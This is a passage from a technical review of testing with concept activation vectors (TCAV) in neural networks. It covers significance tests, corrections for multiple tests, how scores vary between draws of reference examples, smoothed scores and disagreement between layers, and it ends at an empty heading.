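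Ties can be a problem at layers where each run scores 0 or 1. Under the idealised assumptions, 2 in 11 random concepts would score the same in all ten runs, so even a perfect score for stripes would have a p-value of about 0.18. The analyst can increase s, or scale every CAV to length 1 and rank the concepts by mean sensitivity, which rarely produces ties.

A fast estimator makes this test practical. Comparing one real concept with 99 random ones, at 30 runs each, requires 3,000 CAVs. At the speeds reported earlier for the layer before classification in ResNet-50, this would take about 15 minutes with FastCAV and more than 11 hours with a support vector machine. CAVs do not depend on the class, so the same random concepts can be reused for every class at that layer and for every real concept with the same number of examples.

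In one of two common variants, *Robust Semantic Interpretability* shuffles the labels between the concept examples and the comparison images and trains a CAV on each shuffled version. It runs up to 500 permutations, stopping early if a significant result becomes impossible. At a threshold of 0.05, the formula above would allow stopping once 25 permutations had scored at least as far from neutral as the real concept. The paper's own formula omits the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, so it can return a p-value of zero.

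*Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* uses random directions instead of random images, which avoids training classifiers. The paper notes that these directions undersample the regions where real activations are dense. In the shark experiment, uniformly random directions led to more rejections than shuffled labels did, which suggests that such directions understate how much the scores of learned but meaningless CAVs vary.

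Even a well-calibrated ranking can reject only the hypothesis that the concept examples are like random images, and the examples may differ from random images in more than their stripes. A more demanding comparison ranks stripes among other coherent concepts from the same source, such as 47 other textures photographed in a similar way. This shows whether stripes stand out from textures in general, but the result is a percentile and not a strict p-value, because the other textures are not random draws and some may matter to the class.

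### Correcting for many concepts, layers and classes

Published analyses vary in how they correct for multiple tests. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* applies the Bonferroni correction to all its p-values. Rahman and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, but only across the seven concepts in each comparison, not across layers or sets of images.

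The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the J p-values from smallest to largest and compares the jth with jα/J. It then rejects every hypothesis up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose five concepts have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.06 and 0.30. With α = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three concepts are significant. The Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.01 for all five, so only the first is significant.

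The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a broad search, where a few false leads among many true ones do little harm. Bonferroni is better if a single false claim would be harmful, such as a claim that a diagnostic model relies on skin colour. Bonferroni also works however the tests are related, while the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds only if they are independent or related in certain ways. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations* warns that reusing random directions for several candidates would violate this assumption. Relative CAVs raise a similar concern, because a higher score for stripes tends to mean a lower score for dots.

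A rank test needs enough random concepts for its smallest possible p-value to meet the corrected threshold. With 200 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025, that takes at least 3,999. When testing a concept at several layers, the analyst can use fewer random concepts by running each random set through all the layers, recording its most extreme rank at any of them, and comparing the real concept's most extreme rank with these. This accounts for the search over layers and the similarity between neighbouring ones without any further correction.

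Another option is the local false discovery rate, which *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations* uses to screen 500 random directions in a small network. This method estimates the null distribution from the bulk of the test statistics, assuming that most hypotheses are null. The assumption is reasonable for hundreds of random directions but not for ten concepts that a doctor chose because they probably matter. The paper also replaces the TCAV score with the standard deviation of the sensitivities, because too many directions had a perfect score. The standard deviation measures how much the effect varies between inputs, so a concept that raised the output at the same rate for every input would get zero.

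Filtering layers by significance can exaggerate an effect. For the concept "dog", *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) drops every layer whose p-value is above 0.01 and reports the average score of the rest. Suppose a concept scores 0.9 at one layer and about 0.5 at three others, and only the first score is significant. The reported average is 0.9, but the average over all four layers is about 0.6. Showing the scores for every layer and marking the non-significant ones avoids this.

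If someone tries three sets of striped photographs with two estimators and reports only the best combination, they have run six times as many tests as they report. It is safest to fix the concepts, layers, classes and threshold before computing any scores. Rahman and colleagues wrote their decision rules into the analysis code before each run that tested them, and reported the rule that failed as well as those that passed.

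Analysts should also report an effect size with the p-value. For a rank test, the natural choice is the concept's score together with the range of scores for random concepts. For example, an analyst might report a multi-run score of 0.86 from 30 runs, with the middle 95 percent of 199 random concepts scoring between 0.31 and 0.70, and p = 0.005. Readers can then see that 0.86 is well outside the range expected by chance and that 0.65 would have been within it. The estimated change in the logit, described in the previous section, indicates whether the effect is large enough to matter.

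### Testing by betting

Some newer tests let the analyst check the result after every observation without raising the false-positive rate. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) describes the principle as a game. A player starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new observation. The test rejects the null hypothesis once her capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. The rules limit the bets so that she cannot expect to gain if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the probability that her capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays.

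In a simple version for concept sensitivity, the analyst would draw a new set of striped photographs and two new random sets of the same size in each round. One random set supplies the reference examples, and the other is tested as if it were the concept. The player bets half her capital that stripes will have the higher mean sensitivity. If stripes are no different from random images, she wins half the time. A win multiplies her capital by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Eight wins in a row would multiply it by 25.6, enough to reject the null hypothesis. Since every round uses new images on both sides, no shared offset builds up, but the method uses up concept examples quickly.

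The size of the bet affects the test's power but not its validity. If stripes win 60 percent of the rounds, a player who always bets half her capital will lose nearly all of it in the long run, even though the effect is real. If she bets a fifth, her capital grows slowly, typically taking about 150 rounds to reach 20. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* also warns against betting too much, and adapts the bets to the data as they arrive.

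*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses this approach to test how important concepts are to a model's output. The null hypothesis of its global importance test is that the output is statistically independent of the concept across inputs. The player bets on whether real pairs of concept value and output can be distinguished from pairs whose concept values have been swapped between inputs. The test makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution, but it requires a stream of independent inputs and a concept value for each.

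The result means something different from a TCAV score. If zebra photographs usually contain grass, the zebra output and the presence of grass are dependent even if the network does not use grass. The betting test would correctly reject independence, but this would not show that the network uses grass.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs, a statistical technique that Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, address part of this problem by testing each concept while accounting for the others. Suppose an analyst has measured J concepts in every input, for instance by projecting each activation onto each CAV. The analyst then generates an artificial copy of each concept's measurements, called a knockoff, without using the model's output. Swapping any concept's measurements with their knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the measurements, original and artificial, unchanged.

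The analyst then fits a model that predicts the output from all the originals and copies together, and computes for each concept

W = importance of the original − importance of its knockoff

If a concept adds nothing to the prediction once the others are known, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones arose by chance. To keep the false discovery rate below q, the analyst chooses the smallest threshold w for which

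(1 + number of concepts with W ≤ −w) / (number of concepts with W ≥ w) ≤ q

and selects the concepts with W ≥ w. With 12 concepts above the threshold and none below its negative, the ratio is 1/12, which is low enough for q = 0.1.

The numerator is never less than 1, so with q = 0.1 the method selects either at least ten concepts or none. This makes it of little use for testing only a few concepts, such as stripes, dots and zigzags. It also requires knowing the joint distribution of the concept measurements well enough to generate convincing copies, which is difficult when the concepts are closely related.

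The other limitation is that the test controls only for concepts on the list. Knockoffs can distinguish a network that responds to stripes from one whose output varies with the grass around striped animals, but only if grass is on the list. Otherwise, the test may select "stripes" because of the grass. Like the betting test, knockoffs examine how the output varies between inputs, not how it responds to a small step along a CAV, so a concept can pass one kind of test and fail the other without either test being wrong.

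## Measuring and reducing variation between draws of reference examples

A significance test does not change the spread of scores between runs. To reduce that spread, an analyst can put more reference examples into each run (raising N) or average more runs (raising s). Both use up images and computing time, and two papers from 2026 give conflicting advice on how to divide these resources between the two methods.

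### How quickly the direction settles

Wenkmann and Garreau use total variance to measure how much a CAV varies between draws of reference examples. They train many CAVs, each on a separate draw, then compute the variance of each coordinate across the CAVs and add up these variances. If all the CAVs have length 1, the total equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between CAVs from two separate draws.

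Their main result is that the total variance falls roughly as 1/N, so ten times as many reference examples reduce it to about a tenth. For the difference of means, this follows from elementary statistics. The concept examples stay the same in every run, so only the average of the reference activations varies, and an average of N independent draws has 1/N of the variance of a single draw:

total variance of the CAV = total variance of one reference activation / N

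Logistic regression has no such simple formula, so Wenkmann and Garreau prove a result for large N. Let v_N be the CAV from N reference examples, and let v∞ be the vector it approaches as N grows while the concept examples stay fixed. Then √N(v_N − v∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance that does not depend on N. The typical distance from v∞ therefore shrinks as 1/√N, and the total variance shrinks as 1/N. The theorem has four assumptions:

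- The reference activations surround the average concept activation, so that some minimum share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's offset falls at a steady rate to compensate for the growing imbalance between the two groups.
- The CAV does approach a fixed vector.
- Very large activations are rare, which is always true if the activations are bounded.

The theorem assumes that the CAV converges to a fixed vector and shows how fast it does so. The step from the theorem to the variance also needs a technical condition that rules out rare but enormous deviations. Wenkmann and Garreau derive similar results for support vector machines and for concept activation regions.

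They then tested the 1/N rule on images, tables, text, and images with text. For each value of N, from 10 to 300, they trained 50 CAVs, each on a new sample from a pool of between 1,000 images and 50,000 texts, and they repeated the procedure ten times. To the results they fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain however large N became. These are the fitted total variances for the earlier of two ResNet-50 layers:

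| Estimator | N = 10 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 |

A pure 1/N rule would reduce each variance to a thirtieth. The difference of means comes close to this, while the support vector machine keeps more than half of its variance. One possible reason is its optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, which gave Martin different CAVs even from identical examples. Extra reference examples would not necessarily remove that variation. Varying the optimiser's random starting point made little difference in Wenkmann and Garreau's tests, but they tried this only on their small network for tabular data. In the same tests, a stronger weight penalty lowered the variance, and the choice of layer and the scaling of the activations also affected it. They advise recalibrating N for each new architecture,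 layer or implementation.

### Why the score can stay unstable

The sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV and a gradient that does not depend on the reference examples, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The variance of the TCAV score behaves differently because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

In the earlier example with four zebra photographs, turning the CAV by four degrees, to (0.84, 0.543), raises the score from 0.50 to 0.75, although the mean sensitivity barely changes, from 0.105 to 0.104. Turning the CAV two degrees further makes the third photograph's sensitivity negative and returns the score to 0.50.

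The two photographs whose signs flip are borderline inputs. Wenkmann and Garreau report that, to their surprise, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant in most of their settings as N increased, even though the CAV became more stable. Often the variance fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this result to borderline inputs.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that μ is an input's sensitivity along v∞ and that the sensitivity in a single run varies around μ with standard deviation σ/√N. The probability that a run gets the sign wrong is then

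Φ(−√N |μ| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For an input with μ = 0.2σ, raising N from 10 to 300 reduces this probability from 26 percent to 0.03 percent. For one with μ = 0.02σ, it only falls from 47 to 36 percent, and getting it below 5 percent would take about 6,800 reference examples. If μ is exactly zero and the gradient is not, the sign stays a coin flip forever.

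Exact zeros of this kind should be rare in a network whose activations and weights vary continuously. The plateaus in the experiments, which end at N = 300, could therefore come from inputs whose sensitivity is merely close to zero, and the variance might start falling again at a much larger N. A small share of such inputs could produce a plateau, because they all depend on the same CAV and their signs may flip together. For logistic regression at the ResNet-50 layer above, the fitted variance of the score levels off at 0.00134, a standard deviation of about 0.04. Variance of about this size would arise if the signs for 7 percent of the zebra photographs flipped together at random.

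The size of the plateau also depends on the estimator. Taking square roots of the fitted variances gives these standard deviations for the score:

| Model and estimator | N = 10 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, difference of means | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, support vector machine | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| BERT, difference of means | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| BERT, logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.15 |
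| BERT, support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The BERT figures are for the later of two layers in the sentiment classifier. With the difference of means, the standard deviation at that layer falls as 1/√N, with no sign of a plateau. With the other two estimators, it remains large, and the variance of the CAV itself also levels off well above zero. Part of the plateau may therefore come from CAVs that still vary between draws rather than from borderline inputs. The comparison is only suggestive, because each estimator approaches a different direction and so has its own borderline inputs.

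### Averaging several runs

If more reference examples do not stabilise the score, averaging it over several runs usually will. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images into different numbers of runs and found that the variance of the averaged score was roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs, as expected for independent runs whose individual variance stays about the same. When the CAV itself will be used, for example to steer a model or remove a bias from it, they recommend using all the reference examples to compute one CAV, preferably as a difference of means, because this makes its direction more stable. For a TCAV score, they prefer several runs with a modest number of reference examples in each. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs increased the computing time by a factor of about 1.5.

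Splitting a fixed number of reference examples between runs pulls the average score towards 0.5, which the variance does not show. Each run has fewer reference examples, so its CAV is noisier and gets more signs wrong. Suppose the noise in a CAV trained on all the reference examples gives an input's sensitivity a standard deviation of τ, and the true sensitivity is 3τ. This CAV gets the sign right 99.9 percent of the time. If the examples are split equally between five runs, each CAV has √5 times as much noise and gets the sign right only 91 percent of the time. If every zebra photograph were like this, the expected score would drop from 0.999 to 0.91 with no change in the network or the concept.

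Multi-run scores are therefore not directly comparable when the runs used different numbers of reference examples. If one paper reports a score of 0.91 for stripes from runs with 50 reference examples and another reports 0.99 from runs with 500, the two networks may still depend on stripes to the same degree.

### Replacing the hard count with a smooth one

Schnoor and colleagues change the count instead of averaging it. In their α-TCAV, each input contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of its sensitivity as well as the sign:

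α-TCAV score = average of Φ(αS) over the class inputs

An input with zero sensitivity contributes 0.5, one with a large positive sensitivity contributes nearly 1, and one with a large negative sensitivity contributes nearly 0. The parameter α sets how steep the curve is. A very large α reproduces the ordinary TCAV score. An α close to zero gives every input a value near 0.5, so the score barely varies between draws but doesn't show whether the model is sensitive to the concept.

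The analyst spends the whole budget on one CAV and sets α from τ, the standard deviation of an input's sensitivity between such CAVs. Schnoor and colleagues recommend two settings:

- **α = 1/τ.** The contribution Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, given the observed one. This holds if the noise is normal and the analyst has no prior opinion about the true value.
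- **α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)).** The expected score is the same as that of a multi-run score with s runs, but the analyst does not have to train those runs. For s above 2, this curve is flatter than the one for α = 1/τ.

Since τ differs between inputs, so does α. For the difference of means, τ is easy to estimate without computing a covariance matrix for the whole layer. If g is the gradient for an input, the analyst multiplies it by the activation of every concept example and every reference example. The sensitivity is the difference between the two average products, and the covariance formula that Schnoor and colleagues derived in their earlier paper on CAVs gives

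τ² = (variance of the concept products) / n + (variance of the reference products) / N

This is the usual squared standard error for a difference between two averages. Schnoor and colleagues warn against using the spread of sensitivities across the class in place of τ, because that spread also includes real differences between the photographs.

Their example of a weak effect is an input whose true sensitivity is 0.4τ, with a budget that would otherwise pay for five runs. The formulas give the following results for this one input:

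| Score | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One hard vote, whole budget | 0.66 | 0.226 |
| Average of five hard votes | 0.57 | 0.049 |
| Smoothed, α = 1/(2τ) | 0.57 | 0.031 |
| Smoothed, α = 1/τ | 0.61 | 0.078 |

The hard vote is 1 about two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is nearly as variable as a coin flip. Averaging five votes reduces the variance by more than three-quarters but moves the mean closer to 0.5. The smoothed score with α = 1/(2τ) has the same mean as that average and roughly a third less variance. With α = 1/τ, the score is farther from 0.5 and varies more.

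The multi-run score depends on how the examples happen to be divided into five groups, and the reduction of a third comes from removing this dependence. Under the assumptions of Schnoor and colleagues, the smoothed score with the matching α is the average of all multi-run scores consistent with the pooled CAV. They prove that its variance is never larger than that of the multi-run score, for either a single input or a whole class. The proof requires normally distributed CAVs and the true value of τ, so the guarantee may not hold exactly when τ is estimated from a few dozen examples.

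### What the bird experiments add

Schnoor and colleagues tested this on the labelled bird photographs described earlier. They froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small non-linear classifier on top of it. At each budget, from 40 to 400 examples, they redrew the examples for the difference-of-means CAVs 250 times. For the multi-run score, they split each budget among five runs, leaving only eight examples per run at the smallest budget.

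The variance of the class score fell as the budget grew for every method, though generally more slowly than 1/N. The ordinary TCAV score was the most variable throughout. The smoothed score with the matching α was the least variable, and its error was close to that of the multi-run score. Setting α = 1/τ came closest to the correct signs for individual inputs when judged against the direction pooled over all species, but the flatter curve was generally safer when judged against the species-balanced direction.

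Smoothing hardly changed the order of the concepts. The ranking from the smoothed score with the matching α had a correlation close to 1 with the ranking from the multi-run score, and so did the ranking from α = 1/τ with the ranking from the ordinary score. Smoothing is therefore of little use for finding out only whether stripes rank above dots.

The choice of estimator explains much of the apparent disagreement between the falling variance in the bird experiments and the plateaus that Wenkmann and Garreau often found. The bird experiments used only the difference of means, which also has the lowest plateaus, or none, in the ResNet-50 and BERT results above. Schnoor and colleagues also accept that borderline inputs can cause a plateau. In their model, an input with a true sensitivity of exactly zero keeps a variance of 0.25 at any budget. The bird results suggest that few inputs in a real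 class have a sensitivity that close to zero.

Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem defines the variation with the concept examples held fixed, while Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept examples as a random sample too. If single concept and reference activations vary equally, the total variance of a difference of means is proportional to 1/n + 1/N, where n is the number of concept examples and N the number of reference examples. With 50 concept examples, raising N from 50 to 250 reduces this sum from 0.040 to 0.024, but raising N to 5,000 only reduces it to about 0.020. The remaining variance comes from the choice of concept examples, and adding random images cannot reduce it. Wenkmann and Garreau's supplementary experiments are consistent with this, since CAVs became more stable as the number of concept examples increased and the reference procedure stayed fixed.

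This difference also affects the comparison with multi-run averaging. Schnoor and colleagues divide the concept examples among the runs, whereas Kim and colleagues use all of them in every run. The standard procedure therefore loses less accuracy per run than the averaging method that was compared with the smoothed score in the bird experiments. But its runs share the same concept examples, so averaging them cannot remove the error those examples introduce.

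The advice conflicts mainly because the goals differ. Wenkmann and Garreau ask which procedure makes the score repeatable, and for the ordinary count that is averaging. Schnoor and colleagues also ask how far the score is from the one a noise-free CAV would give, and dividing the budget can increase that distance. For the input with a true sensitivity of 3τ, one CAV trained on all the examples is clearly better than five weaker ones. For an input with a true sensitivity near zero, a single CAV's vote is close to a coin flip, so averaging or smoothing is better.

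### An earlier remedy: adversarial CAVs

In *Adversarial TCAV* (2020), Soni, Shah and colleagues had already tried to make the linear classifier itself less dependent on the random images. They add adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to make the concept examples harder to classify, so that the classifier has to leave a larger margin between the concept and random examples. To separate the two groups more clearly, a second version also uses a Gram–Schmidt step, which removes from one vector the part it shares with others.

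Recall is the share of images containing the concept that the classifier puts on the concept side. For the concept "fins" in the image network VGG16, average recall over 50 random seeds rose from 18.35 to 76.83 percent with adversarial training, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 11.08 to 3.44 percentage points. For "tail", the standard deviation fell from 20.85 to 6.4 points. The paper's abstract attributes the 6.4 to the Gram–Schmidt version, but the results table lists it under the simpler version and lists 12.88 for Gram–Schmidt.

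These are large improvements in detecting a concept, but weak evidence about TCAV scores. Recall depends on the classifier's threshold as well as its direction, and TCAV uses only the direction. A classifier that put every image on the concept side would have 100 percent recall for every seed, whatever its CAV. Showing that adversarial training stabilises TCAV would require comparing the spread of the scores themselves, ideally against scores from CAVs computed as a difference of means on the same examples, a simpler method that also reduces the variation.

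### Dividing a fixed budget

The fitted curves make it possible to calculate how best to divide a given number of reference examples. Suppose that the score from one run has a variance of a/N + b and that B reference examples are available for s = B/N separate runs. The variance of the multi-run score is then

(a/N + b) / s = (a + bN) / B

If b is above zero, a smaller N always gives a more stable average. If b is zero, N drops out, and dividing the budget has no effect on the variance at all. For 2,000 reference examples, the fitted curves for the later BERT layer give these standard deviations:

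| Division of the budget | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 40 runs with N = 50 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 10 runs with N = 200 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 1 run with N = 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The last row extrapolates well beyond the largest N that Wenkmann and Garreau tested. With logistic regression, their advice to use many modest runs is clearly right. With the difference of means, all three divisions are equally stable, and the single run has the advantage that it doesn't pull the score towards 0.5. An analyst can find out which case applies with a short pilot study:

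1. Compute 30 scores with N equal to the number of concept examples, and another 30 with four times as many reference examples. With a fast estimator, this takes minutes.
2. Compare the standard deviations. If the larger N cuts the standard deviation in half, the variance follows the 1/N rule, and a larger N is as good a use of images as more runs. If it hardly changes, use the remaining budget for more runs.
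3. Compare the means. If the mean moves noticeably away from 0.5 at the larger N, the smaller one is distorting the score. Keep increasing N until the mean settles, even if this leaves fewer runs.
4. Set the number of runs from the precision required. If d is the standard deviation at the chosen N, an average with a standard error of e needs about (d/e)² runs. For d = 0.15 and e = 0.03, that is 25. A score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 100 independent runs always give a standard error of 0.05 or less.
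5. If sN exceeds the number of images available, try the difference of means or the smoothed score before reusing images. Runs that share reference examples are not independent, so their average is less precise than the formula suggests.

When only the direction matters, the analyst doesn't need a pilot. A single difference of means, computed with about five times as many reference examples as concept examples, has a total variance within 20 percent of the lowest that the concept examples allow, provided individual activations vary equally in both groups. Wenkmann and Garreau's theory covers much larger imbalances, but held-out accuracy is misleading there. With 50 concept examples and 5,000 reference examples, a classifier that never detects the concept is right 99 percent of the time, so the analyst should average the accuracies for the two groups.

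None of these choices reduces the variation that comes from the concept examples. The analyst can estimate this variation by dividing the striped photographs into two random halves and computing a multi-run score from each, with the same N and s. If the two scores differ by much more than their standard errors, collecting more striped photographs will help more than drawing additional random photographs.

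## Choosing layers and handling disagreement between them

Averaging over runs makes a score repeatable at one layer, but the score for the same concept and class can be quite different, and just as repeatable, at another. In 2018, Kim and colleagues plotted scores for every layer of GoogLeNet and found that the pattern across layers depended on the concept. Stripes influenced the zebra class in earlier layers, while a race concept affected the "ping-pong ball" class more strongly in layers closer to the output.

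*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports how much concept scores vary between layers of GoogLeNet. For the zebra class, stripes averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.19 across layers, and dots averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.22. At the layer mixed4e, stripes, dots and zigzags all scored high, so an analyst who tested only that layer could conclude that dots matter to the model's classification of zebras.

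Held-out accuracy is not enough to choose a layer. Low accuracy can rule out an early layer for "car", but accuracy does not help to choose a layer for "red", because Kim and colleagues found colours easy to detect at every layer.

### Why a CAV has no exact counterpart at another layer

Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if a step along one has the same effect on the network as a step along the other. Let a be an input's activation at an earlier layer and f the part of the network that leads from there to a later layer. Let u be the CAV at the earlier layer and v the CAV at the later one. They are consistent if, for every input,

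f(a + u) = f(a) + v

Everything after the later layer then receives the same numbers whichever step the analyst takes. Since v is one fixed vector, the difference f(a + u) − f(a) has to be the same for every a. Differentiating with respect to a gives f′(a + u) = f′(a), so the slope of f must repeat itself after each step of u. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

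where M is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector and g repeats with period u, so that g(a + u) = g(a). The step then adds Mu, which is v. A linear f meets the condition, because g can be constant.

Ordinary networks don't meet this condition because their units are non-linear. The most common kind, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Raising its input by 1 raises its output by 1 if the input starts at 3, by 0.5 if it starts at −0.5, and not at all if it starts at −3, so no single v fits every case. A network could in principle meet the condition by computing a periodic function between the two layers, but the period would have to coincide with the CAV, which Nicolson and colleagues consider unlikely.

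The proof rules out only an exact match for every input. TCAV uses only the signs of the sensitivities, so two CAVs can fall short of an exact match and still give the same score. Nicolson and colleagues measured how far apart CAVs are in practice by computing the length of f(a + u) − (f(a) + v), with each step scaled to 1 percent of the average length of the activations. For stripes in ResNet-50, this error was smaller than for CAVs learned from random images, so the CAVs from the two layers had something in common. Adjusting v by gradient descent to minimise the error reduced it further, but not to zero.

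Images synthesised from ResNet-50 CAVs for the concept "car" showed box-like shapes unrecognisable as cars for earlier layers, and whole sections of cars for later layers. The CAVs seem to represent different aspects of the concept, even though they were trained on the same examples with the same label.

### When the scores contradict each other

Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic shapes and found that a step towards "cross" raised the logit for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next, although linear classifiers detected shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy at both. In ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity, although classifier accuracy for stripes was above 96 percent at every layer tested.

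To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues compared each significant score with the average score of random CAVs at the same layer. If p is the share of layers where the concept scores above that average, their consistency score is |2p − 1|. It is 1 if all layers are on the same side of the average and 0 if they are evenly split.

| | Synthetic shapes | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
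|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Evenly split | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Score of 0.5 or lower | 23% | 14% |

The ImageNet figures cover eight layers. If all eight are significant, an agreement score of 0.5 means that six layers point in one direction and two in the other. Choosing each layer's direction by coin toss would give an average of 0.27. Layers therefore usually agree on the direction of an effect, but they conflict often enough that drawing a conclusion from a single layer is risky. Some of the conflicts may be due to chance, because random concepts can also pass the t-test used to select significant scores. The agreement measure also ignores the size of the effect, so sensitivity scores of 0.55 and 0.95 count as full agreement.

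Contradictory scores can both be correct, as a small example shows. Suppose that the earlier layer produces one positive number, z, and the later layer produces two:

p = z

q = max(0, z − 2)

The zebra logit is 3q − p. The striped examples have z = 4, the reference examples have z = 1, and a faintly striped zebra has z = 1.5. At the earlier layer, a small step towards stripes raises p but leaves q at zero, so the sensitivity is −1. At the later layer, the average activations are (4, 2) for the striped examples and (1, 0) for the reference examples, so the CAV points along (3, 2). A step in that direction raises q directly, and the logit rises. If every zebra photograph were like the faintly striped one, the TCAV score would be 0 at the earlier layer and 1 at the later one.

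A score therefore applies to only one layer. If the zebra logit rises along the stripes CAV at layer 4.1, concluding that the model relies on stripes still requires support from other layers or from another kind of test.

### Why each run scores 0 or 1 at the last layer

In many networks, the last activation z determines the class logit through a linear formula:

h(z) = w · z + b

The gradient is w for every input. The sensitivity is therefore w · v for every zebra photograph, so the TCAV score for one CAV is 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise. The same holds one step earlier if the only operation in between is average pooling, which takes the mean over all positions in the image. With P positions, the gradient for each feature at each position is its weight in w divided by P, which is also the same for every input.

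A multi-run score at such a layer is the share of CAVs for which w · v is positive. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a classifier that sorts portraits by hair colour. At the last block of Inception v3, with CAVs trained by support vector machines, the concept "necktie" had an average score of 0.533 for the class "not blond", with a standard deviation of 0.507 over 30 runs. Sixteen runs with a score of 1 and fourteen with a score of 0 would produce exactly these figures.

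When the CAV is the difference of means, the product w · v has a simple interpretation. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the concept and reference examples,

w · (μ₁ − μ₀) = (w · μ₁ + b) − (w · μ₀ + b)

The right-hand side is the average zebra logit of the striped examples minus that of the reference examples. The analyst could calculate it without a CAV by running both sets through the network and comparing the outputs. The difference does not depend on the zebra photographs, so a score at this layer cannot show whether stripes matter for some zebras and not others.

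Nicolson and colleagues leave out such layers in their ImageNet experiments but include one, layer 4.2, in their melanoma analysis. There, the concept "ruler" scored above the random level at layer 3.4 and below it at layer 4.2. This conflict is weaker evidence than it looks because each run at layer 4.2 could score only 0 or 1.

In the shuffled-label test by Rahman and colleagues, the largest TCAV effect without real labels was 65 percent of the usual size in the middle layers and 90 percent in the last layers. TCAV was therefore worse in the last layers at distinguishing a classifier that had learned the diagnosis from one that had not.

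### Using the last layer in place of earlier ones

Aslam and colleagues use the linear last step to save time. They call the activation just before this step the penultimate layer. If the score there predicts the scores at earlier layers, the single product w · v can replace the gradients for all the class inputs. The penultimate layer is the pooled activation in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3, and the last activation before the final linear step in the text model RoBERTa.

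They tested the idea on 50 pairs of concept and class from five datasets: celebrity faces, skin lesions, synthetic shapes, ImageNet and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Their agreement score is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the TCAV scores at two layers. A layer that scored 0.5 for every concept would have an agreement of at least 0.5 with any other layer, so 0.5 is the value to beat. These are the figures for ResNet-50, with the layers closest to the output first:

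| Layer | Faces | Skin lesions | Synthetic shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 3.4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

All columns but the last use the difference of means, under the name SignalCAV. The high values in the first row largely follow from the network's architecture, because only average pooling separates layer 4.2 from the penultimate layer. With the same examples, both layers must give the same score. In the lower rows, which are more informative, agreement on faces stays perfect, but the face concepts, such as moustaches and lipstick, are closely tied to the gender that the network was trained to predict. On ImageNet, where the only concept was stripes, agreement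 falls well below 0.5. This fits Nicolson and colleagues' finding that stripes affected "tiger" and "leopard" only at a late layer.

The pattern across layers is less regular in other networks. In DenseNet-121, agreement on faces was 0.20 at the layer nearest the output and 1.00 at the one before it. Across the three image networks and four image datasets, agreement exceeded 0.75 in 45 of 60 cases with the difference of means and in 35 with the support vector machine. In RoBERTa, agreement was 1.00 at all five layers with the difference of means, compared with 0.44 to 0.70 with the support vector machine.

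Aslam and colleagues recommend using the penultimate layer's score for any of the final five layers. For complex problems such as ImageNet, they recommend switching to a support vector machine, which gave higher agreement between layers. The switch is hard to justify, because if analysts choose the estimator that makes layers agree, the agreement is no longer evidence that the layers behave alike. Agreement also rises if noise pulls both layers' scores towards 0.5.

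The shortcut reduced running time by 12.5 to 31.9 percent on the face data, depending on the network and layer. The saving is modest because the analyst must still compute activations for the concept and reference examples and learn a CAV. For a one-off analysis, this saving hardly justifies giving up the earlier layers. It may be worthwhile for someone who computes scores repeatedly while training a network, which is one of the uses Aslam and colleagues have in mind.

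### Is the estimator to blame for unstable scores?

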